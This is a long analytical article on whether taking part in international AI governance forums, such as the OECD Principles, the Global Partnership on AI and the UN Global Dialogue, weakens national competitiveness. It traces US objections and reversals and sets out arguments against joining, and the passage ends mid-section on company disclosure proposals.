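# Does joining international AI governance forums early harm a country's competitiveness?

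## What are international AI forums, and how could joining one make a country less competitive?

International AI forums are standing bodies or recurring meetings where governments discuss AI policy. They range from groups of a few wealthy countries to UN meetings open to every state. They mostly produce soft law, meaning principles, declarations and codes that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal obligation.

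Governments disagree about whether to take part in AI forums while the technology is still changing fast. Some see the forums as a way to learn from one another and influence texts that other countries will write anyway. Others suspect that the talks gradually lead to rules that slow domestic companies while foreign rivals pull ahead. Testing that causal claim requires knowing which forum, which kind of participation and which measure of success a critic has in mind.

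### The main forums

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as part of a Recommendation. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, call this Recommendation the first intergovernmental document on AI. Governments that adhere to it promise their best efforts to carry it out. According to the OECD, the Principles were also the basis for the AI principles that G20 leaders endorsed in June 2019. A year later, a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI (the Partnership), which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024.

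The G7's Hiroshima Process, which began in 2023, is aimed at companies more than governments. It consists of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a reporting framework for describing how they follow it. Political interest in it has been uneven. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that the nine declarations G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process.

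The AI summits have no treaty or fixed membership. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credit the first two with a declaration on the safety of advanced AI, voluntary commitments from leading companies and an international scientific report. They consider the lack of a formal framework a strength because it let the meetings follow one another quickly. In Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Organisers of earlier summits contributed to this assessment, so it is not independent, but the commitments are documented.

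The newest forum is part of the United Nations and consists of a scientific panel and an annual meeting. The UN General Assembly created it through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the meeting as open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society.

| Forum | Began | Members | Main output | Legal force | Source |
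|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | 38 OECD members and eight other countries | Recommendation to governments, revised in 2023–24 | None; a political commitment | Golpayegani and colleagues |
| The Partnership | 2020 | 44 countries at the 2024 merger; Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026 | Joint work on applying the OECD Principles | None | OECD |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Code of conduct and reporting framework for developers | None; companies take part voluntarily | Tanner and colleagues |
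| AI summits | 2023 | No fixed list; the host invites | Declarations, company commitments, a scientific report | None | Velasco and colleagues |
| UN Scientific Panel | 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Annual report without policy prescriptions | None | UN General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2025 | Open to all 193 UN member states | Annual summary by the co-chairs | None | United Nations |

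No forum in the table can place a legal duty on a company, and the agreements they produce are generally not legally binding on states either. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI, modeled on those for climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Member states committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the panel and dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the result as a minimal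 agreement among governments that still disagreed on substance.

The Panel and the Dialogue have narrow mandates, and neither may deal with military AI. The Panel's members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion.

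The consensus did not last. In September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote over the Panel's membership and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative argued the UN should keep to its core missions and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". This is the competitiveness objection, although the Panel she opposed has no power to regulate.

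The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counts over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries; EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three international lawyers, puts the figures at more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. The main product was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs released on 8 September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports. In it they saw governments converging on four points:

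- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

These are the co-chairs' observations, and no government signed them. The Secretary-General also announced a child safety pledge and a network for building AI capacity. An online hub listed more than 350 voluntary commitments and initiatives from governments and other participants.

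There is little agreement behind those four points. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan and Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay put human rights law at the centre of theirs. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme that the three lawyers thought could yield commitments. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. A delegation in Geneva would therefore have heard many requests for computing power and training, rather than demands for new restraints on its companies.

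The Dialogue cannot license a model, inspect a company or fine anyone, and the UN says it is "not a negotiating forum". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that it cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and argues that it is most useful for linking other countries' technical standards.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat larger task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects this work to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes. Anyone worried about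 drift toward binding rules has reason to watch it, since a text agreed among governments carries more weight than a chair's summary, though still far less than law.

### Attending, endorsing and regulating

Arguments about "joining" tend to conflate three acts: attending a forum, endorsing a text, and regulating. Attending means sending a delegation, which takes up officials' time. Endorsing means adding the government's name to a declaration or a set of principles, and critics can later quote that text against the government. Regulating means passing a domestic law that companies have to obey, which can cost them money.

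The American record shows that attending a forum, endorsing its texts and regulating AI are separate decisions. Five months after voting against the Panel, the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke for adoption and economic growth. Attending committed her government to nothing, since there was no text to sign. In Paris in 2025, the United States declined to sign the text on offer. Between 2019 and 2024, however, it endorsed the OECD Principles, the G20 principles, the Partnership, the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty, according to CSIS. Federal licensing of AI did not follow. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order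 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. One country under two quite different administrations proves little about the rest, but its record shows that a government can endorse several texts without regulating.

The EU has taken all three steps. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that the last step makes a legal difference because an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies in the single market, without further laws from member states, whereas the OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts create no legal obligation even for the governments they address.

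### What competitiveness means, and why its measures disagree

A country's competitiveness in AI is how well its AI sector does compared with those of other countries. Researchers measure it by the number of leading models, new firms, patents or skilled people, the amount of investment, or the share of businesses and individuals who use AI. A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another in the same year.

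Building AI and using it are separate activities. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most other countries would have no such models whether or not they joined a forum or passed a law, so counting models is no use for detecting harm from either. Those countries may still differ a great deal in how many of their hospitals, banks and small firms use foreign models.

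The available figures also tend to measure what is easy to count. The Panel criticises standard measures of AI capacity for counting inputs (investments, training programmes, institutions) and missing the surrounding conditions and human skills that make governance effective. Spending is a poor guide to economic results. The Panel found that researchers cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on individual tasks add up to gains for a whole economy.

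Whether a country appears to be losing competitiveness also depends on whether we measure levels or shares. Suppose its AI investment grows from $4 billion to $6 billion while the world total grows from $40 billion to $90 billion. Its investment has risen by half, but its share has dropped from 10% to under 7%, so a minister can claim success while the opposition claims decline. The share is usually the better measure because competitiveness is relative, but it may fall because of a boom in one other country rather than policy at home.

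A rule could also improve one measure of competitiveness while worsening another. At the February vote, the British representative said trust was essential for AI systems to spread through daily life and public services. If he is right, a safety law might increase adoption while discouraging some investors, and a study that measured only venture capital would show only a loss.

### How a seat could turn into lost ground

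Joining a forum makes a country less competitive only if four things happen in order. First, joining has to lead the government to endorse a text. Second, the text has to become a domestic rule through hardening, in which a statute, treaty or binding standard incorporates soft law. Third, the rule has to take up companies' money or staff time, or delay their work. Fourth, these burdens have to make the country less competitive against rivals that don't bear them. Researchers can test each step separately, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

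The link between joining a forum and signing its texts is the easiest to check, because lists of participants and signatories are public. A government can take part and refuse to sign, as happened in Paris. Forum texts can also favour lighter regulation. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington that backs a pro-growth approach to AI.

Showing that a forum's text caused a law is harder. Even if the law came later and borrowed the forum's wording, the government may have wanted it all along. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the OECD adopted its Principles, but 25 European countries had already signed a declaration on cooperating over AI in 2018. A fair test would compare what a country did after joining with what it would have done had it never joined.

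The cost of a rule shows up in compliance budgets, postponed launches and investment figures. Critics of forums could fairly stress that a forum can also create costs without a law. The companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit took on work that no statute required. A study of laws alone would miss that expense.

Whether AI rules make a country less competitive depends on who else bears the cost of complying. The EU's AI Act applies to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a country's exporters may bear the cost of European rules even if the country joins no forum. Common standards could even lower costs, because shared evaluation methods would, Chatham House argues, spare companies from certifying the same product several times. The concern about competitiveness is strongest when a rule binds only domestic companies and their main rivals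 sell in the same market without following it.

A sequence like this is less likely to happen in full than any one of its steps. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would happen one time in sixteen. The real odds are unknown and surely differ by country.

To estimate the effect of a rule, economists mostly rely on two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. Say country A passes an AI law, and the number of new AI firms there goes from 100 a year to 120, while in country B, which has no such law, it goes from 80 to 110. A gained 20 and B gained 30, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 firms a year, provided that the two would otherwise have grown by the same number. Synthetic control replaces B with a weighted mix of countries that matches A's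 earlier path. If country C went from 130 to 150, a mix of 60% B and 40% C starts at 100, just like A, and ends at 126. The estimated loss is now 6 firms. (A real study would match many years, not one.)

Both methods need a comparison group that stayed outside. Researchers can usually find one for a national law, but there is almost none for the Global Dialogue, which had 163 delegations in Geneva. Countries outside the smaller forums tend to differ from the members in wealth, size and the state of their technology industries even before talks begin.

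## Why did the United States refuse to join the Global Partnership on AI, and then join?

Fear that joining an AI forum could make a country lose its lead shaped American policy from 2018 to 2020. Canada and France had proposed a body to study AI, which became the Partnership, and the United States was the last G7 country to join. American officials publicly explained both the refusal and the reversal, and the Canadian government published early drafts of the plan, so readers can check the explanations against the design.

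### The Canadian and French plan

The Partnership began as a modest proposal. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ministers from the two countries called on 7 June for an international study group of government experts and people from science, industry and civil society. The group would analyse how AI was developing and share research results and best practices. The statement predicts that AI could make both economies "more competitive" and does not mention regulation.

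By December 2018 the study group had become an International Panel on AI, which France promoted as a counterpart to the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. According to the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister, the panel's analysis would "guide AI policy development". Drafts from May 2019 contained stronger commitments for governments. Under the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Under the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they would also commit to ten shared values when developing and using AI themselves, including accountability through "robust privacy and ethical frameworks".

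None of this was legally binding, but a government that had promised to advance the panel's conclusions would have found it awkward to ignore the panel if it called for regulation. The American suspicion therefore had some basis in the text.

G7 digital ministers discussed the plan in Paris on 15 May 2019. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the EU. The United States attended but is not on the list. Japan is listed, but six months later its vice minister for innovation policy said that his government was not yet taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear" (Science|Business, *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council*, 2019).

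### The American objections

Michael Kratsios, who would reject "global governance" of AI at the UN in 2025, was already handling technology policy in the White House. In a May 2019 speech at the OECD (text on the LittleSis database), he warned that a rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would "only cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments". He was talking about regulation in general and did not mention the panel. In the same speech, he praised the OECD's AI Principles for their light touch. The United States and 41 other countries then approved the principles, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), a US Commerce Department article.

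So the American government was willing to endorse a text on AI while it opposed a new body. At the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, it also joined the other members in agreeing to keep exploring ways to "understand and share" research results and best practices on AI and to bring together international initiatives. *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) quotes the passage, which describes much the same work as the panel was meant to do but does not mention the panel.

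The administration disliked the partnership's policy role. Kratsios later told Fox News that the pact had seemed "overly focused on regulation" and paid too little attention to research, development and commercialization. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) adds that White House officials feared damage to US technology companies, but notes that the group's recommendations were not legally binding and that it could not regulate private companies.

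A recommendation could therefore hurt an American company only if a government turned it into law. The US government could decline to do so. Foreign governments might adopt such laws, which would affect large American companies selling in their markets, but a US boycott would not have stopped them. Kay Mathiesen, a specialist in computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that even if the United States stayed out, its companies might have to follow whatever rules the rest of the G7 developed. The indirect version of the objection is therefore closer to an argument for joining.

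Another complaint was that the proposed panel would duplicate existing work, an objection that applied whether or not rules were likely to follow. *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, Chivot's December 2018 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, listed UN and EU efforts that already covered much of the ground. Chivot also doubted the analogy with climate science. She argued that climate researchers can assess evidence about an objective fact, but no expert panel can settle how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to focus on joint research and deployment.

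Chivot objects to wasted effort, which is a real but small problem. This objection also helps explain why basing the Partnership's secretariat at the OECD was a natural compromise. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) reports that the United States supported this placement so that the two bodies would coordinate closely.

### Why Washington changed its mind

In January 2020 Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, warned that the American refusal would help China export its authoritarian approach to AI. He told *Wired*, in remarks quoted by TNW, that Western countries that did not want a Chinese model needed "some rules that must be common". His argument is unlikely to have reassured the US administration, which objected to rules.

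The United States reversed its position on 28 May 2020, when G7 science ministers met by video and agreed to launch the Partnership. Their declaration, G7 (2020), gave it an initial focus on the Covid-19 pandemic. Kratsios, by then the US chief technology officer, gave two reasons for the change.

One reason was China. He told Bloomberg that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but considered this one an important check on China's approach to AI (*US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, South China Morning Post). He accused Beijing of using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic, and said Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the UN.

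Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) interpreted the US concern as Chinese influence inside the new group. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement to Fox News that China could not join because it did not meet the group's principles. It seems more plausible that Washington wanted a group of democracies to offset bodies that included China.

The United States also joined because the Partnership had become less threatening. In the Associated Press interview, which appears in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), Kratsios said American negotiators had worked hard to establish that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". He credited the change to a year of negotiations and a revised scope for the group.

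It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, found the decision "a bit surprising" after the earlier discussions and attributed it to China's rapid progress, according to Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*, an article in a Dutch government newsletter. China's ambitions in AI were not new in 2020, but the pandemic and the trade war had sharpened the rivalry. The narrower mandate also meant that joining no longer required a concession on regulation. The sharper rivalry and the narrower mandate were probably both necessary.

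Either way, competitiveness had become an argument for joining. In 2019 Kratsios feared that regulation would give authoritarian states an advantage, but a year later he presented membership as a way to resist them.

### Did the founders change the design to suit Washington?

Officials explaining a reversal have an incentive to say they won concessions, so the documents are better evidence than the interviews. The table compares the Canadian drafts with the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and the Partnership's *Terms of Reference* (2022).

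| | Canadian drafts, 2018–19 | The Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Name | International Panel on AI | Global Partnership on AI |
| Purpose | Analysis to guide AI policy development | Applying AI and agreed principles, rather than developing high-level norms or policy |
| Values | Ten of its own | Those in the OECD Recommendation |
| Members' commitment | To consider and advance the panel's conclusions | To advance responsible AI and the shared values, without legally binding obligations |
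| Secretariat | Independent | At the OECD |

The design moved toward what the Americans wanted. The explicit limits on policy work and legal effect come from the terms as revised in 2022, so members may have tightened the wording after the launch. But Kratsios's remarks show that the US government understood the Partnership to have these limits from the start.

It is less clear how much of the change the United States caused. Brookings says US membership led to the new name, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. But Canada and France were already using the new name at Biarritz in August 2019, nine months before the United States joined. They may have chosen it to win the Americans over, in which case Brookings would still be right about the motive.

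The secretariat has a similar history. President Macron announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host it, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The blueprint that Science|Business described the following month already included a working group on innovation and commercialisation, the subject Kratsios thought the pact neglected. By then, Science|Business wrote, the negotiations had mainly involved French and Canadian officials.

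Brookings credits the United States with suggesting the OECD Principles as the Partnership's foundation. That is plausible, since American officials had helped draft them, but there was also a practical reason to drop the ten values. The OECD adopted its Principles within a week of Canada publishing its draft declaration. Most of the governments that had shown interest in the panel had just approved those Principles, so they had little need for a second list.

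The limit the United States cared about most was keeping the experts away from policy, and some large European governments wanted this too. Brookings reports that these governments insisted that officials with formal mandates should write AI policy, in places like the OECD and the European Commission.

### What the Partnership produced, and what it cost

The Partnership launched on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported its four working groups, which covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada promised up to C$10 million over five years for the Montreal centre, and Quebec another C$5 million.

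According to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), 100 to 150 experts volunteered six to eight hours a month to work on reports and applied projects. They could make practical recommendations about using AI in line with the agreed principles.

The Partnership achieved little, which Brookings attributes to unstable funding, control of the substantive work by the two founding countries, and above all confusion about the mission. Experts had expected to make policy recommendations, while governments wanted technical tools for carrying out policies they had already agreed. Meanwhile, the OECD's expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents. The Partnership's clearest success was diplomatic. It grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, adding countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

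There is no known American law, federal rule or cost to a US company that stems from membership. The 2022 terms make one unlikely, because membership creates no obligations under domestic or international law and a country can leave by sending a letter. The most serious penalty for acting against the shared values is expulsion, which requires a two-thirds vote of ministers.

The United States also had a policy on AI regulation before it joined. In January 2020, four months before the reversal, the White House proposed guidance for federal regulators that aimed to create trustworthy AI "without stifling innovation".

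At most, the Partnership burdened companies by taking up staff time. An industry expert who gave eight hours a month would have spent 96 hours a year on it, about two and a half working weeks, and participation was voluntary. Governments paid for the secretariat, at first mainly through voluntary contributions and later in equal shares. Brookings estimates that any new international body needs $5 million to $7 million a year. Divided among 29 members, that would be roughly $170,000 to $240,000 each, a trivial sum for the US government.

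The absence of harm is good evidence against the prediction that joining the Partnership would hold back American companies, but weaker evidence about forums in general. The Partnership produced few useful outputs, partly because the United States had demanded a limit on its policy work, so it was never likely to change American law.

### The merger with the OECD

The Partnership ceased to be a separate body after talks on a new hosting agreement for its secretariat broke down. The existing agreement, under which the OECD hosted the secretariat, was due to expire in December 2023, and members extended it for six months while a working group looked for a solution. According to the Partnership's concept note (2024), the group proposed either keeping the existing structure and moving the secretariat elsewhere, or combining the Partnership with the OECD's AI work. Members chose the second option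 in March 2024 and settled the details by late June.

The merger brought the Partnership closer to policymaking than Kratsios had said it would be. Its new Plenary, in which every member has a seat, can approve guidance documents and policy frameworks, and Brookings expects the Partnership's work to feed directly into OECD soft law. Critics of forums could reasonably call this drift, since a government that joined a body with no policy role belonged, four years later, to one that helps shape recommendations.

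The United States also gained more control over the results. The old Partnership generally decided contested questions by a two-thirds vote, so other members could overrule the United States. The merged body decides by consensus, so a single member can block a report. The United States also had a place on the steering group that prepared the Plenary's decisions for the rest of 2024. Two years later, it was asking the G20 not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to TNW's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

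## What is the case against joining?

The US government is the most forceful critic of international AI forums. American companies lead the field, so the country has the most to lose if common rules slow them down. American officials objected to one proposed body in 2019, and since 2025 they have objected to international governance of AI in general, with arguments that other governments can also use.

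### What American officials have said

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025) quotes the speech in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as an example of thinking he opposes. Vance also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He advised governments to be wary when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may mainly protect that company. The United States declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but about 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China.

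In September 2025, Kratsios presented the American position to the UN Security Council. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, it was that the UN is the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. Steidler's sympathetic summary, *Kratsios On AI*, took the message to be that the United States would lead the world in AI in perpetuity. Kratsios added an economic reason at the New Delhi summit the following February, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

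In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, unveiled an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, at the second Pax Silica Summit, a US-led meeting on technology and supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He contrasted "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to build every layer of the technology at home, with "innovation sovereignty", in which it helps to produce the next breakthroughs alongside trusted partners. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, called global AI governance a myth and named the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation as two places where it was developing.

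Landau said more than 20 countries supported the initiative. The text is itself the product of a forum, since it has that many supporters and was launched at a recurring summit. The administration evidently accepts international meetings on AI if it chooses the other participants and the text favours growth. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* Helberg describes himself and his colleagues as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but open to working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes.

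At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his adviser Kratsios telling the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that Kratsios did not see rapid progress as a reason to pause development and that he affirmed American support for diplomacy and dialogue.

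Few governments sided with Trump. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. But this isolation doesn't make his argument wrong, since if one country is ahead, we would expect most others to be more relaxed about restraints on it.

Together, the speeches make a serious case. AI will determine much of countries' future economic and military strength. Private companies built the American lead without global rules. Every universal forum includes countries that trail the United States and would gain if it slowed down. Restraints worded the same for everyone would therefore set the United States back more than those countries.

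### Britain's different reasons

Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but its explanation was nearly the opposite of the American one, though commentators often mention the two refusals together. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain was asking for a more specific text, while Vance was asking for less regulation. The official explanation may be incomplete, since Britain was courting a new American administration at the time, but it does not concern the competitiveness of British companies.

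British policy since then makes it even harder to treat Britain's position in Paris as support for the American view. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, prepared to tell other governments that the world must pursue guardrails for AI (The National, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026). In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the country as an honest broker. His first UN speech combined this push for global rules with an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

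The British government also rejects the trade-off that Vance described, and expects joint action on safety to help the economy. In a written answer in November, a Foreign Office minister said the aim was to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Five arguments that people run together

Complaints about "global governance" include at least five different arguments. In most of them, joining harms a country's competitiveness only if the forum's text becomes law, but two don't require this.

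| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Repeated talks produce firmer texts each time. A government that accepted the early ones finds the later ones hard to refuse. | A country that joins ends up with rules it would have rejected at the start. | Endorsed texts turn into domestic law. |
| Outvoting | Most members have no leading AI companies, so restraints cost them little. Rivals can draft texts and gather votes. | The forum restrains the leader more than anyone else. | Texts bind the leader even when it votes against them. |
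| Disclosure | Forums ask what AI systems can do and how they fail. Rivals can read the answers. | Taking part gives away some of the lead. | Companies reveal useful information. No law is necessary. |
| Uncertainty | Investors commit money years ahead. Joining makes future rules look more likely. | Investment falls before any rule exists. | Investors react to membership itself. No law is necessary. |
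| Cheating | Rules cost whoever follows them. Nobody can check whether a rival does. | The honest signatory falls behind. | The text becomes a costly rule at home and a dead letter abroad. |

### Drift

Kratsios's remark of September 2026 is the clearest official statement of the drift argument, and events that month gave him evidence for it. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI eleven weeks after the first UN Global Dialogue. A day later, the UN Secretary-General asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. These calls show that some of the governments and officials who take part in the talks want to go beyond discussion.

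The argument's weak premise is that joining a forum makes later texts hard to refuse. The United States sent a delegation to Geneva in July, but this did not oblige it to join the call for an oversight body, and it did not join. A smaller country that relies on its neighbours' goodwill might find it harder to keep refusing, so the premise is more plausible for Norway than for the United States. Whether forum texts have become law is a historical question. Despite the danger of drift, Kratsios continued to take part and supported dialogue while objecting to what might follow. His position supports watching a forum closely rather than leaving it.

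### Outvoting, and a vote that tests it

A rival can use a forum to put pressure on the leading country. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China also called for public oversight of technology companies and more open-source cooperation. Such demands fall most heavily on companies that sell access to closed models, the best known of which are American. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had already repeated Kratsios's 2020 complaint that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards.

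The Security Council, however, is a poor test of whether other countries can outvote the United States, because the United States can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly is a better test because each of its 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. In late November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because abstentions don't count toward the majority.

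Much of this fits the argument that a country that joins can be outvoted. Russia drafted the text, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The 79 countries in favour were 58% of those voting yes or no, though only 41% of the membership, and they outvoted most of the rich democracies. According to Kommersant, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the supporters wanted to build their digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. Cuba's delegate wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in setting the rules.

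The list of objectors fits the competitiveness argument less well. In February only Paraguay had voted with the United States against the UN Scientific Panel. This time Ireland objected on behalf of the EU, which regulates AI more heavily than almost anyone. Ireland said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before proper discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. The United States had a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. So the vote did not split countries by whether they want AI rules, and few of the reported objections concerned competitiveness.

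The text also contains little that could restrain a company. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but adoption would not make it binding, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The vote therefore confirms that a rival can win a majority over the leader's objections, but it is no evidence that losing such a vote harms the leader.

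Staying away would also have left the outcome unchanged, with one fewer vote against. Majorities can work in the leader's favour too. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored or backed it, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The risk of being outvoted is a better reason to prefer bodies that decide by consensus, such as the merged Partnership, than to avoid forums altogether.

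### Disclosure

Disclosure could hurt a country even if no text became law. The harm would depend on what companies had to reveal, which varies widely among the proposals that company leaders made at the September 2026 Security Council meeting, described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for fast reporting of incidents. A competitor could learn from a test score or an incident report how good a model is or how it failed, but little about how to build one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further, proposing evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities. Foreign inspectors might learn a good deal from such systems, depending on the design. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing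 open models, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI system did during a task. Those could be valuable to a rival, who might study them or train a model on them.

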